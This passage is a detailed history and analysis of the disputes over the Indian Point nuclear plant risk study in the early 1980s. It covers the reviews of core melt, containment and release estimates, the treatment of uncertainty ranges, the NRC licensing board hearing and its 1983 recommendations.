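GAO describes Sandia's final report as only slightly different from the draft. That is true of the estimates for failures inside the plant, which rose from 19 to 22 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years at unit 2 and from 27 to 28 at unit 3. As part of those estimates, the final report lowered the figure for ruptures of the valves between the reactor and the residual heat removal system from 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per year at unit 2 and 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ at unit 3 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ at both. The estimates for fires, earthquakes and wind, found by subtracting inside failures from the overall totals, changed much more. Between the draft and the NRC staff's testimony, they fell by about 40 percent at unit 2 and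 rose by about half at unit 3. Some of that change may not be Sandia's, since other NRC witnesses covered external events and fires.

### Whether the gap mattered

The staff told GAO that the differences were not significant. They thought the owners' team had understated its uncertainty, and that the staff's figures would have fallen within a properly wide range. Some NRC reviewers called the twentyfold hurricane correction "modest in an absolute sense".

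This argument has some merit. If the owners' curve for unit 3 is roughly lognormal, it gives about an 8 percent chance that the true frequency is above the staff's 1 in 1,500, so the owners' team had not ruled out the staff's answer. The review may also have been biased toward higher frequencies, because looking for omissions can only add accidents. When a consultant to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked whether Sandia had searched equally hard for excessive caution, Israel could not say whether it had made a point of doing so.

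But more uncertainty is itself a reason for a higher estimate. On a lognormal curve,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(upper bound / median) / 1.28.

With unit 2's median of 1 in 2,500 and upper bound of 1 in 1,000, this gives a mean of about 1 in 1,900, close to the published figure. If the median is right but the upper bound should have been 1 in 500, the mean rises to about 1 in 1,100, nearly the staff's estimate. If the owners' team drew its range too narrowly, as the staff believed, its mean was probably too low as well, so the gap still matters even though the argument explains it.

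In its draft, Sandia treated factors of two as insignificant but said that a fourfold increase "may be significant". The fourfold increase was in core melts in which pressure slowly builds until the containment fails. At unit 2, their estimated frequency rose from 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻³ per year, almost entirely because of fires, earthquakes and hurricanes. Few people would die soon after such a release, but it could cause many cancers. David Okrent, a member of the committee, objected to treating all factors of two alike. Doubling the earthquake figure adds hundreds of times as much to the estimated core melt frequency as doubling the figure for a valve rupture.

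Sandia had little confidence in the absolute numbers for external events, including its own, and recommended using them only for comparisons, such as between the two units. But the comparisons also varied. A core melt was 2.5 times as likely at unit 2 as at unit 3 in the study, 2.8 times as likely in Sandia's draft, and 1.5 times as likely in the staff's final figures.

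## Disputes over containment, consequences and uncertainty, 1982 and 1983

Sandia checked the analysis only up to the point where a core melts. Other reviewers asked whether the containment would hold, how much harm a release would do, and how uncertain the answers were. Brookhaven National Laboratory helped NRC staff build their own containment analysis. Argonne National Laboratory reviewed parts of the Indian Point study for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards between June and September 1982. In *Review of the Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study*, Avery, Cho and colleagues (1982) found the Indian Point study so similar to the Zion study that most of Argonne's earlier criticisms applied to both. They thought the analysts had probably understated the uncertainty about the containment considerably, and had not properly defended their estimates of how much radioactive material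 would escape.

### Fans, sprays and the water tank

Each containment at Indian Point had fan coolers and two sets of sprays. One set drew water from a storage tank and stopped when the tank ran dry. The other reused water that collected at the bottom of the building. The owners' analysts did not count on the second set, partly because a core melt might disable it. They assumed instead that operators would refill the tank and keep the first set running throughout the accident. GAO reported that NRC and Sandia reviewers questioned this assumption because the plants' emergency procedures did not cover refilling the tank for that purpose.

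Several reviewers also complained that nobody had shown the fans would survive a core melt. Sandia left the question open because research on it was still going on, and Berry and colleagues also left it open for Zion. For Indian Point, Sandia calculated what would happen if the fans failed and nobody refilled the tank. In that calculation, late core melts without containment cooling became much more frequent, but the NRC judged the increase in risk to be slight.

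The staff's melt frequencies suggest why. James Meyer of the NRC and Trevor Pratt of Brookhaven presented them in testimony that appears in the NRC's *In the Matter of Consolidated Edison Company of New York* (1983). At unit 2, they expected about 74 early melts without containment cooling per 100,000 reactor-years. If the fans also failed in every late melt, the total would rise by only 10. But the staff expected planned protection against fires, earthquakes and hurricanes to cut the 74 to about 8, and the same 10 would then more than double the total. At unit 3, the total would rise from about 4 to 14. The fans would therefore matter much more once the owners had fixed the plants' other weaknesses.

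### What the staff and Brookhaven calculated instead

Meyer and Pratt used four containment event trees, each with ten yes-or-no questions. They simulated the melt with a computer program called MARCH and estimated the release with another called CORRAL. Some of their results were higher than the owners' and some were lower.

If a molten core is not cooled, it breaks down the concrete floor beneath it. Limestone concrete gives off a lot of gas as it breaks down, and the staff's earlier work had found that the pressure would burst the building before the core got through the floor. The owners' analysts had also assumed a burst. Samples showed that Indian Point's concrete was basalt, which gives off less gas, so Meyer and Pratt put the chance of a burst at only 40 percent if the space under the reactor was dry. This correction favoured the owners, because a slow burst would release about a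 third of the core's radioactive caesium after some 13 hours, while a melt through the floor would take about three days and release only a thousandth of the caesium into the air.

Meyer and Pratt were more pessimistic about melts *with* cooling. Even with the fans and sprays running, they expected the containment to fail in about one early melt in five, usually through the floor. They expected burning hydrogen to break the building in about 3 melts in 100, releasing some 6 percent of the caesium. The owners' analysts gave a serious release about 1 chance in 10,000 in most melts with cooling, according to tables that Avery and colleagues reproduced. The teams sorted releases differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

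Adding up the frequencies in the staff's testimony gives these results for all core melts:

| What happens to the containment | Unit 2 as it stood | Unit 2 after fixes | Unit 3 as it stood | Unit 3 after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It holds | 27% | 63% | 40% | 73% |
| The core melts through the floor | 42% | 24% | 35% | 20% |
| Pressure slowly bursts it | 30% | 10% | 23% | 5% |
| Other failures and bypasses | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

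The row for slow bursts includes a few accidents with broken steam generator tubes. The owners had told the public that most melts would be contained without a significant release. By the staff's figures, that was true of unit 2 as it stood only if the release from a melt through the floor counted as insignificant. The staff took this kind of release seriously enough to analyse contamination of the Hudson River separately.

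The staff's estimates were closer to the owners' claim that only 1 melt in 1,000 could cause early deaths. The staff's two most severe release categories together account for about 1 melt in 800 at unit 2 and 1 in 1,300 at unit 3. Slow bursts are in the next category, though, and could also cause early deaths if people do not get away in time.

The staff also agreed with the industry about steam explosions. They put the chance that one would break the containment at 1 in 10,000, a hundredth of the Reactor Safety Study's estimate.

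The reviewers and the owners disagreed about where the containment building would fail. The owners' engineers expected it to fail in the cylindrical wall, well above the floor. NRC engineers found that the steel lining might tear where the wall meets the floor, at 118 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, and that the reinforcing bars would yield extensively at 126. Meyer and Pratt therefore put the chance of failure at 50 percent at 116 pounds and 98 percent at 126. Avery and colleagues cited a Los Alamos calculation that placed Zion's weak point at the same joint. If pressure builds slowly, a weaker joint mainly makes the building fail sooner, but in a hydrogen burn the pressure peaks and then falls, so the joint's strength can determine whether the building fails at all.

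Meyer and Pratt also assessed a package of new equipment that would burn off hydrogen, cool the containment without power and keep the space under the reactor flooded. Assuming the plant's other fixes were complete, and allowing for faults in the new equipment, they estimated that it would cut slow bursts of the containment at unit 2 from 3.5 to 0.6 per 100,000 reactor-years.

Commonwealth Edison had already answered similar criticisms of the Zion study from Argonne. Lentine denied that the containment probabilities were optimistic. The company argued that the temperatures and pressures in a melt might be quite uncertain, but that where the analysts had used a token probability, they had found conditions far from the levels that mattered, such as the building's failure pressure. This defence is reasonable as long as the simulations describe the right building and include every important process,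 but the dispute over concrete shows that much can depend on one property of the floor.

Two experts testifying for the NRC staff said the owners' study was thorough in investigating how severe accidents could threaten the containment (NRC, 1983).

### How much would escape

Both sides had reason to think the standard release estimates were too high. Meyer and Pratt explained that CORRAL did not fully allow for radioactive particles clumping together in the containment, and left out material that would stay inside the reactor system. The question was whether anyone could quantify these effects.

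The owners' analysts did so with a "source term multiplier", which gave probabilities to releases smaller than the standard ones. At Zion, according to Argonne, it cut the effective release and the resulting harm by more than a factor of ten. Avery and colleagues found a similar reduction at Indian Point. For accidents that start inside unit 2 and kill at least 100 people early, they listed these frequencies from the owners' study:

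- median: 1 × 10⁻⁹ per year
- upper bound: 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year
- point value: 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ per year

The point value, which the owners' analysts seemed to use interchangeably with the mean, is 49 times the median and three times the supposed upper bound. A lognormal curve with this median and upper bound would have a mean only about nine times its median, so ordinary skew does not explain the gap, which Avery and colleagues attributed to the multiplier. A reader who took the upper bound as cautious would unknowingly have relied on a disputed adjustment.

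Meyer and Pratt saw little basis for the probabilities behind the multiplier and kept the older release estimates. That choice was also a judgement, and probably a pessimistic one. The owners' approach was better in principle because it tried to describe what the analysts believed, but such a large reduction needed more evidence than reviewers could find in the study.

### CRACIT and the evacuation

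The last stage of the owners' calculation, which estimated deaths and injuries from radioactive releases, was the hardest to check. It used CRACIT, a program that belonged to the lead contractor, Pickard, Lowe and Garrick. The company had not published the program, so reviewers could not fully examine how it worked. NRC staff instead ran the government's CRAC program, which gave them a second estimate but could not show whether the first contained a mistake.

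CRACIT had one outside test, in which the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of industrial countries, compared it with CRAC and other programs. GAO reported that in preliminary results CRACIT agreed "reasonably well" with CRAC. The abstract of NEA's final report, *International comparison study on Reactor accident consequence modeling* (1984), is more cautious, stating that the models use a variety of techniques and assumptions and give different estimates. Such comparisons are rare. Van Oudenaren, Grupa and colleagues (2024) describe a new one, with six institutions, as the first large international comparison in 30 years.

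The early comparison also left out the evacuation model, the part of CRACIT that most worried reviewers. The model was complicated and very different from CRAC's, and the NRC told GAO that no comparison of the two existed.

The owners' analysts did not account for earthquakes or hurricanes slowing the evacuation, even when an earthquake was strong enough to wreck the plant. Yet they estimated that earthquakes and high winds would cause 39 percent of core melts at unit 2. Earthquakes also accounted for at least 76 percent of two of the three kinds of release that could cause early deaths there. A consultant to the advisory committee and one of the groups opposing the plants objected to the evacuation assumption, and NRC staff acknowledged that the owners' model had probably underestimated the harm.

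Nobody outside could say by how much without the program, but the staff's figures show where the omission mattered. Meyer and Pratt separated melts caused by regional disasters from the rest so that colleagues could assume a slower evacuation for them. These melts made up about a third of the total at unit 2 as it stood, but only 2 percent at unit 3. They also caused 44 percent of the slow bursts at unit 2. The staff expected about eight hours' warning of such a release, which is much less useful if bridges are down or trees block the roads.

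GAO's account does not include the owners' answer to this criticism. GAO's auditors did not evaluate rebuttals, partly because they lacked time and partly because the owners were reluctant to provide them during the hearing.

### How wide the ranges should have been

Reviewers generally agreed that the owners' ranges of uncertainty were too narrow, though none of them knew how wide they should be. NRC reviewers thought it quite plausible that the true risk lay above or below the ranges. A consultant to the advisory committee who looked at the containment thought the risk estimates might be ten times too high or too low. Some of these doubts concerned omitted accidents and mistaken models, which wider ranges for pumps and valves would not account for. Reviewers also objected to how the analysts had set the ranges for equipment.

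As at Zion, the analysts usually widened a published range by treating its 5 and 95 percent bounds as 20 and 80 percent bounds, but they made exceptions for pipe ruptures and some other rare events. On a lognormal curve whose published bounds are ten times above and below the median,

σ = ln 10 / z and mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

where z is 1.645 for 5 and 95 percent bounds and 0.842 for 20 and 80 percent bounds. The widening changes the mean enormously:

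| Published bounds treated as | σ | Mean ÷ median | Mean of the rate squared ÷ median squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 95 percent | 1.40 | 2.7 | 50 |
| 20 and 80 percent | 2.74 | 42 | 3.2 million |

The last column matters when two identical valves must both fail. The valves share the same uncertain failure rate, so a high value raises the chance of both failing, which depends on the rate squared. In this example, widening the range raises the mean by a factor of about 63,000. Easterling, one of Sandia's reviewers, pointed to a real case in the Zion study, the valve rupture that lets reactor water bypass the containment. Its mean frequency changed by about four orders of magnitude depending on which percentiles the analysts chose. A consultant to the advisory committee concluded that if the study had done this, the method could produce "any answers one wishes within the four orders of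 magnitude".

Commonwealth Edison's reply began with the old saying that consistency is the hallmark of mediocre minds. Lentine wrote that the team had tried to be consistent about using its judgement, and had widened a range only where the result matched what the analysts believed. Lentine argued that the example showed only that the mean is a misleading measure, but also conceded that the Zion report had not explained that widening was a first step, after which the analysts could accept or reject the widened range.

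The analysts had some reason to reject the wider range here. The Zion study estimated the frequency of the valve rupture at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per year. If that figure used the narrower range, as the reply implies, widening the range would have raised it to roughly once in 900 years, which few engineers would have believed. But choosing a range by checking whether the answer looks right makes the result depend heavily on what the analysts expected to find. An outsider cannot easily tell this judgement from a preference for a low number.

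Argonne's reviewers had suggested widening the ranges further by treating the published bounds as 25 and 75 percent bounds. The company answered that this would make no significant difference, because Zion's own records would correct the starting estimate. That is true of a valve with thousands of recorded tests, but there are almost no records of pipe ruptures to correct the estimate. The analysts had therefore made some of their exceptions in cases where the choice of range had the most effect on the result.

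Still, their method did not always favour the owners. The study put the frequency of large pipe breaks at unit 2 at 1.9 × 10⁻³ per year, compared with 1 × 10⁻⁴ in the Reactor Safety Study, and Sandia National Laboratories attributed the high figure to the Bayesian method. If the owners had only wanted a low estimate, they could have used the Reactor Safety Study's figure, which had been used in an NRC-sponsored study of an Arkansas reactor.

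Sandia also recalculated the ranges for several accident sequences with an adaptation of classical statistics, which does not start from the analysts' prior beliefs. The results did not differ significantly, and the NRC inferred that the choice of statistical method was not a large source of error in most sequences. But Sandia compared the methods only for accidents that start inside the plant, where data are most plentiful, and even there it found a few sensitive cases where the analysts had no Indian Point data or had not used them. It did not compare them for earthquakes, fires and storms, which dominated the estimate for unit 2.

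Some estimates rested on very little data. Avery and colleagues found that the estimate of fire frequency in cable spreading rooms was based on two fires in 301 room-years and a "somewhat arbitrary" prior. By a standard classical calculation, two fires in that time are consistent with a true rate between about one in 850 room-years and one in 48.

The NRC staff told the hearing that they had not formally calculated the uncertainty in their own risk estimates, mainly because nobody could derive the effect of omissions and imperfect models mathematically. This was honest, but it left the owners' analysts open to criticism for their uncertainty ranges when the staff had not attempted any. The owners' ranges were probably too narrow, but they gave reviewers something definite to dispute.

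### Why the "other" category missed the pipe break

The study's "other" category should have allowed for the cooling-water pipe break that Sandia identified. According to GAO, it did not, because the analysts had given the category a low probability on the grounds that no unlisted accident had yet happened.

The pipe break passes that test easily. Sandia's draft put melts from this cause at unit 3 at 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Even if every reactor in the world had been equally vulnerable, the chance of seeing none in about 2,500 reactor-years, roughly what the world's power reactors had accumulated by 1982, would have been

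e^(−2,500 × 0.00014) ≈ 70 percent.

The owners' lower count of 1,500 reactor-years would make it 81 percent. An accident frequent enough to raise the study's core melt estimate for unit 3 by nearly three-quarters would therefore probably not have appeared in the record. Other reactors also provided poor evidence about Indian Point, because the danger depended on details of its piping and on how quickly its operators could connect city water. Finding the danger required tracing what each pump needed to work.

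The category also did not account for known omissions, such as sabotage. The NRC said that nobody could estimate its likelihood. Opponents of the plants replied that reactors so close to New York might be more attractive targets than others. If so, leaving out sabotage would make Indian Point look better in a comparison of sites.

### GAO's verdict

GAO published its report in May 1983 to answer questions from Richard Ottinger, who chaired a House subcommittee on energy. It concluded that the owners' analysts had identified the main contributors to risk at Indian Point but not the precise level of risk, which they might have underestimated or overestimated. Many reviewers had still praised the owners' study as the most complete, credible and readable PRA so far.

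GAO called the peer review "incomplete and limited". The advisory committee had hired seven consultants, most of whom made only cursory reviews. Argonne's review was the most extensive, but it covered only a few sections. The NRC's fire consultants could not check every detail without redoing the analysis. The opponents of the plants could not afford a risk study of their own and planned to look for specific flaws instead. Poor documentation hindered all of them. A Sandia analyst found some of the human error estimates "difficult to impossible" to evaluate.

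GAO did not independently test the study or the reviews, so its verdict summarizes what the reviewers told it. The owners' team had worked for two years, while Sandia's check, the largest one completed, took six months.

GAO also warned against comparing plants by their core melt frequencies. In its example, two reactors each had an estimated frequency of one core melt in 2,500 years, with a possible error of a factor of ten either way. The true frequency could be one in 250 years at one reactor and one in 25,000 years at the other. The commissioners had asked the Licensing Board to compare Indian Point's risk with that of other plants, which GAO thought would be extremely difficult.

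## The Indian Point hearing and the Commission's decision, 1982 to 1985

Sandia, Brookhaven and the other reviewers had checked the Indian Point study mostly by reading it and redoing parts of the calculation. At the special hearing, lawyers for people who wanted the reactors shut could question the analysts under oath. The NRC's commissioners had written in 1980 that nobody could make a final judgment on the plants' safety until all parties had examined the evidence in detail and had a chance to present their own.

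Plaine explained that the three judges of the Licensing Board could only make findings and recommendations, and that the commissioners would decide. According to the NRC's *Discussion of Indian Point Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1984), the transcript of a later staff briefing, the judges sat for about 55 days and took testimony from roughly 221 witnesses. The hearing transcript ran to more than 15,000 pages, not counting written testimony and exhibits.

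In April 1982 the board admitted 17 parties besides the NRC staff and the two owners. The private groups among them, called intervenors, included UCS, the New York Public Interest Research Group, Friends of the Earth and the New York City Audubon Society. The hearing opened in June with emergency planning and stopped in July when the commissioners sent the board new instructions.

### The rule that everyone must discuss probability

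The instructions of 27 July 1982 (CLI-82-15) dealt mainly with "contentions", the specific claims that a party wants to prove. The judges had to drop any contention that lacked a specific basis or seemed unlikely to help answer the commissioners' questions. Before considering a proposal for new safety equipment, the judges had to find that the plants posed a significant risk despite the measures Denton had ordered in 1980, and that the equipment would significantly reduce that risk. An intervenor who wanted a filtered vent therefore had to present part of the case for it before the judges could consider the proposal.

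The most disputed instruction concerned probability. The commissioners had ruled in 1981 that anyone who described a release must also discuss its probability, and they found that the board had not applied this rule to the parties' testimony. The judges wrote back in August to ask whether the commissioners really intended this instruction.

Four commissioners argued about the answer on 10 September, in a meeting recorded in the NRC's *Affirmation/Discussion and Vote* (1982). John Ahearne, who had proposed the rule, said he already knew that a large release near New York would be disastrous. He could not judge whether such a release was more likely at Indian Point than elsewhere, and had supported the hearing to find out. Victor Gilinsky agreed that the final record needed to cover both the likelihood and the consequences of a release, but saw no reason why each party had to address both,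 because a group might understand the effects of radiation well without having the money or expertise to analyse pumps and valves.

Ahearne replied that he wanted a "discussion", not a calculation, and that nobody had to hire a consultant. Gilinsky asked how much discussion would be enough, "five pages, ten pages?", and whether the parties would have to use algebra. Ahearne left that to the judges. James Asselstine objected that he could not find the rule in the earlier orders, and that parties should not have to search meeting transcripts to learn what the commissioners wanted.

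Gilinsky's argument was logically stronger. If one witness shows what a release would do and another shows how likely it is, a judge can multiply the consequences by the probability. But Ahearne's worry was also reasonable, since a regulator learns little from testimony about tens of thousands of deaths if nobody connects it to an accident that could happen at the plant.

The order that followed on 17 September (CLI-82-25) eased the burden. Individual witnesses could testify about consequences alone if their party, or a group of parties working together, also discussed probability. They could take their figures from others, including the owners. This let intervenors take part without a risk study of their own, but often left them starting from numbers they distrusted.

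The Power Authority tried to make the rule stricter by arguing that each intervenor must present its own witnesses on both subjects, because the board had never formally combined the groups. In an order of 1 October, published by the NRC, the judges called this a "frivolous assertion" and let the groups go on sharing witnesses.

The NRC had reconstituted the board in September. James Gleason now chaired it, and Oscar Paris and Frederick Shon sat with him.

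### What the intervenors could do without a study

The new board narrowed the intervenors' main contention, which had covered every kind of harm from early deaths to contaminated wildlife areas. The revised contention was that the probabilities and consequences of accidents combined to produce unacceptably high risks to health and property, both near the plants and as far away as New York City. Its supporting points were that the owners had not shown they could recognise an accident quickly enough to order the right protective action, that no emergency plan covered the city, and that contamination of the Hudson could reach the beaches at Coney Island and Rockaway.

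The judges made up for some of this narrowing by asking their own questions. They required the owners and the NRC staff to address the Indian Point study and all the reviews of it. They asked whether a new NRC report on "precursors", events at reactors between 1969 and 1979 that could have led to severe core damage, cast doubt on the study's probabilities. They also noticed that Sandia's draft had left out pressurized thermal shock, which can crack a brittle reactor vessel. The staff thought they could deal with this for all plants together, and a review of eight other reactors had found that it would pose no hazard for some years. But that review had not estimated probabilities, so the judges ordered the staff and the owners to say what the risk was at Indian Point.

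The judges also helped intervenors with little money by using government-funded work. A strict reading of the July instructions would have confined the judges to the written material that an intervenor had submitted in support of its proposed equipment. But they decided that the commissioners could not have meant them to ignore recent NRC reports, and in a few instances they used such reports to support contentions whose sponsors had never cited them.

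The intervenors otherwise relied on a few expert witnesses and on cross-examination. Jan Beyea and a colleague, Palenik, had already testified about the consequences of a release without giving probabilities, which the judges invited all parties to supply. Robert Weatherwax criticised the owners' study. Gordon Thompson and Steven Sholly argued for a filtered vent and pointed to the Barsebäck reactor in Sweden, which was due to have one by 1986.

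In the dispute over the vent, the intervenors could not produce a design specific to Indian Point. The owners argued that Barsebäck was a boiling water reactor whose containment had less than half the volume of Indian Point's, and that nobody had analysed the Swedish design for Indian Point (Power Authority of the State of New York, *Power Authority's Response to the Commission's Order of July 30, 1984*, 1984). Thompson conceded that adapting it might take more research. The owners put the cost at up to $100 million. They were right that no such design existed, but only they had the drawings and the money to produce one, and they did not want the result to favour a vent.

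Cross-examination also hurt the UCS side, which needed it most. A UCS witness who had listed sites where an accident could have severe consequences admitted under questioning that there were 25 of them, which made it harder to present Indian Point as exceptional. The Power Authority also quoted Weatherwax's statement that probabilistic risk assessment offered the best models for estimating risk.

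That last statement is consistent with the main argument of the Union of Concerned Scientists (1984), which accepted that a PRA can reveal a plant's weak points. It objected that the method could not provide an honest estimate of how likely an accident with many deaths was, which was the question before the board. It argued that the uncertainties were too large and that the analysts had too much freedom to manipulate the result. The group complained that the staff and the owners answered only that the study was state-of-the-art, or the best anyone could do.

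### The cases of the staff and the owners

NRC staff had more resources than the intervenors, but they too depended on the owners for their description of the plants. Frank Rowsome, their main witness on risk, told the commissioners in 1984 that the staff had based their estimate of core melts on a critical review of the owners' model. They checked its logic, verified the leading accidents and added some that were missing, but left alone the parts that did not seem important. Most of their disagreements with the owners over the core-melt estimate were therefore about accidents that someone had already recognised as important. The staff analysed the containment and the harm to the public independently.

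Rowsome and Roger Blond testified that the risks at Indian Point were not well outside the range for other plants. Moore (1984), in *NRC Staff Response to the Commission's Order of July 30, 1984*, set out their reasons, several of which did not depend on a calculated probability:

- Each unit had three diesel generators, and the two units could also call on three gas turbines. The witnesses knew of no other plant with as many backup power sources.
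- At other plants, three to six pipes could let reactor water escape outside the containment if the valves on them failed. Each Indian Point unit had one such pipe.
- The containments were better than average.
- The population around the site was about ten times the average, but the risk to a person living nearby was probably average or well below it.

The witnesses thought the risk to society as a whole was "probably average to above average" compared with other plants, though few other studies covered earthquakes, fires and storms. Rowsome compared severe releases from all causes at Indian Point, after the planned repairs, with those from internal failures alone at other plants, and Indian Point came out roughly average. This comparison was biased against Indian Point because the other plants' figures left out accidents from other causes, so it gives some support to the staff's conclusion.

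The staff also compared the reactors with ordinary dangers. According to Consolidated Edison's comments (Con Edison, 1984), the staff found that, within 50 miles, accidents at the plants added about 2.5 parts per million to the existing risk of accidental death and 11 parts per million to the existing risk of death from cancer. The company misplaced the decimal point when it converted these figures to percentages, writing 11 parts per million as 0.00001 percent instead of 0.0011 percent.

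The staff averaged the risk of early death over everyone within 50 miles, although lethal doses reach only about 10 miles. By the 1970 census, 80 times as many people lived within 50 miles as within 10. If all the early deaths fell within 10 miles, the added risk to people there would be about 200 parts per million of their existing risk of accidental death, or one part in 5,000. This is still small, but much larger than the correct 50-mile average of 2.5 parts per million.

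The owners' public overview had put cancer deaths from other causes within 50 miles at 30,000 or more a year. The cancer figure of eleven parts per million amounts to about a third of a death a year. That is an average over long periods with no accident and very rare accidents that each cause hundreds or thousands of cancers.

The owners went further and denied that a disaster of that kind was possible. Their experts William Stratton, Walton Rodger and Thomas Potter testified that the release estimates from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study were at least 1,000 times too high. They cited data from Three Mile Island and other accidents, where physical and chemical processes had trapped much of the radioactive material. By their estimates, no accident at Indian Point would cause early deaths, even if no one left or took shelter for 24 hours. According to Con Edison, a staff witness conceded that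 the NRC had no data contradicting this and that the older method gave overestimates.

That concession was narrower than the company suggested. The staff already thought the old release estimates were too high, but a lack of contrary data did not show that they were too high by a factor of 1,000, especially for kinds of accident that had never happened.

### The recommendations of October 1983

The record closed on 29 April 1983, and on 24 October the judges sent the commissioners their recommendations (LBP-83-68). All three agreed that the plants could keep running with reasonable assurance of public safety. They found that the calculated risks of early death and cancer were very small fractions of the other risks people near the plants faced. They thought a severe release was probably no more likely than elsewhere and perhaps less so. They also found that the staff's results "did not differ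 markedly" from the owners'. The staff's core melt frequencies were two to three and a half times the owners', so the judges evidently regarded differences of that size as minor.

They also credited the Indian Point study and Sandia's review with significant safety improvements. By then the owners had put padding between two buildings that might collide in an earthquake, improved fire protection at both units, and accepted a rule that unit 2 must shut down when a hurricane threatened.

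The judges did not recommend a filtered vent or a separate containment to take excess pressure, though they left the question open in case later studies showed that either was worthwhile. The measures they did propose were modest:

- The staff should investigate whether unit 2 ought to take protective action when the National Weather Service issued a tornado watch or warning.
- Unit 3 should install a system to detect loose parts.
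- Unit 2 should bring its limits on radioactive iodine into line with the NRC's standard ones.
- Both units should set up a "safety assurance program".

Two of the judges, Paris and Shon, thought the averages they had calculated for yearly harm from the two plants were the best available but gave an inadequate picture of the danger. An average combines many accidents of very different likelihood and size into one number, which can make people too certain. They therefore went further than Gleason could accept and asked the commissioners to take separate account of very unlikely accidents with very large consequences at sites such as Indian Point, Zion, Limerick in Pennsylvania and Salem in New Jersey. They suggested that the NRC might require at such sites that "the risk decrease as potential consequences increase".

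Gleason dissented from this one recommendation. He thought it singled out Indian Point and a few other sites for special treatment, although the staff had found no reason to place Indian Point well outside the normal range. It also brought back the practice of discussing consequences without their probabilities, which the commissioners had twice forbidden. The law required a reactor to give the public "adequate" protection, and Gleason thought his colleagues were asking for something closer to absolute. They had relied partly on the 1980 task force's discussion of risk, which predated the Indian Point study and the resulting repairs. He therefore thought the owners had probably already achieved any further reduction the task force had in mind.

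Paris and Shon replied that they did not want anyone to ignore probabilities and were only warning the commissioners against reading the product of probability and consequence uncritically. This was a weaker claim than their original recommendation, which would have changed what a regulator requires of a plant as well as how he reads risk estimates. Moore called the recommendation "rather ambiguous", and the reply did not clarify it.

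### Two sites with the same expected deaths

An invented example helps to separate the arguments. Two reactors have the same number of expected deaths per year, but one is in the country and the other is near a city:

| | Country site | City site |
|---|---|---|
| People whom an accident could kill | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Frequency of a deadly accident | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
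| Deaths in the accident | 10 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| One resident's average risk per year | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 200 million |

Someone who judges plants by expected deaths will treat the two alike. On the majority's principle the city reactor is worse, because its accident is so much larger. One common way to express this is to raise the number of deaths to a power *a* greater than 1 before multiplying:

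weighted risk = frequency × deathsᵃ

With *a* = 1.2, the city reactor's weighted risk is about four times that of the country reactor. To equalize the risks, the city reactor's owner would have to make the accident four times rarer, or once in 40 million years. With *a* = 2, the city reactor's weighted risk is 1,000 times that of the country reactor, and the accident could happen only once in 10 billion years. The Power Authority complained that the proposed standard was undefined. This was a serious defect because the choice of *a* determines whether the city plant needs a minor repair or has to close.

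The best argument for giving deaths in large accidents some extra weight is that one accident that kills 10,000 people can also empty towns, overwhelm hospitals and ruin land for years, while a thousand separate accidents that kill ten people each would not. But an analyst could count those losses directly and add them to the deaths. It is then harder to explain why a person who dies with 9,999 others should matter more than one who dies with nine. A regulator who gave deaths at the city site four times the weight would choose to save one life there over three at a rural site.

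Con Edison objected on grounds of fairness. In the example, a resident of the country site already runs ten times the risk of a resident of the city site. If the NRC requires safety improvements only at the city reactor, the difference grows. Commissioner Joseph Hendrie had made the same point when the commissioners planned the hearing. A regulator can choose to equalise the risk to each person or the risk to each community, and Con Edison was right that Paris and Shon had made this choice without discussing it.

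Their warning about averages has a stronger basis, though, and it requires no special dislike of large disasters. Nobody can measure a frequency of 1 in 10 million years. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the city site's figure is right and a 1 percent chance that the analysts missed something and the true frequency is 1 in 10,000. The average frequency is then

0.99 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1 in 900,000 per year.

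Expected deaths rise from 0.001 to 0.011 a year, 11 times the original figure. The same mistake at the country site would mean a deadly accident every ten years, which people would soon notice. People can therefore detect large errors from experience much more easily in the country estimate than in the city one. A regulator who cares only about expected deaths still has good reason to worry more about the city site, unless the analysts have allowed for such mistakes. At Indian Point they mostly had not, since the staff had not formally calculated their uncertainty and most reviewers thought the owners' ranges were too narrow.

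This supports Paris and Shon's advice to treat the averages cautiously, but it does not show that Indian Point needed a different legal standard from other plants, which was Gleason's main complaint.

### The comments of 1984

On 30 July 1984 the commissioners ordered the staff to comment on Gleason's dissent and invited the other parties to do the same. The staff sided with Gleason. Moore pointed out that both the staff and the owners had presented full risk curves, which show rare large accidents separately from common small ones, so nobody had hidden the large accidents in an average. That is true, but the curves only displayed those accidents, and the commissioners still had to decide how much weight to give them.

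Both owners supported Gleason too. The Power Authority called the recommendation unlawful and unconstitutional. It also argued that a vent would make the worst accident less likely but no less severe, and that if dense population mattered, the NRC should address it in a general proceeding for all such sites. Con Edison added that the hearing record did not show that hundreds or thousands of people might die, because no one had answered the owners' evidence on releases. It treated the safety assurance program as a product of the majority's disputed reasoning, although Moore listed the program among those measures all three judges had endorsed.

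UCS rejected the argument that the danger at Indian Point was tolerable because Zion and Limerick were nearly as bad. It said the commissioners had known from the start that the hearing would raise questions for a whole group of densely populated sites, with Indian Point as the leading example. UCS also argued that the sites looked alike only in average weather and after an average release. In worse weather or after a larger release, it said, Indian Point ranked worst for virtually every kind of harm.

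The group's most striking evidence was a comparison of two official estimates. UCS took the 1980 task force's figures, for both reactors together, and set them beside those that the Licensing Board drew from the hearing record in 1983:

| Yearly average, both units | Task force, 1980 | Licensing Board, 1983 | 1983 figure ÷ 1980 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts | 0.00002 | 0.0007 | 35 |
| Early deaths | 0.00044 | 0.00018 to 0.00038 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
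| Early injuries | 0.00054 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 296 to 444 |
| Latent cancer deaths | 0.00048 | 0.26 to 0.29 | 542 to 604 |
| Property damage outside the plant | $1,500 | $410,000 to $450,000 | 273 to 300 |

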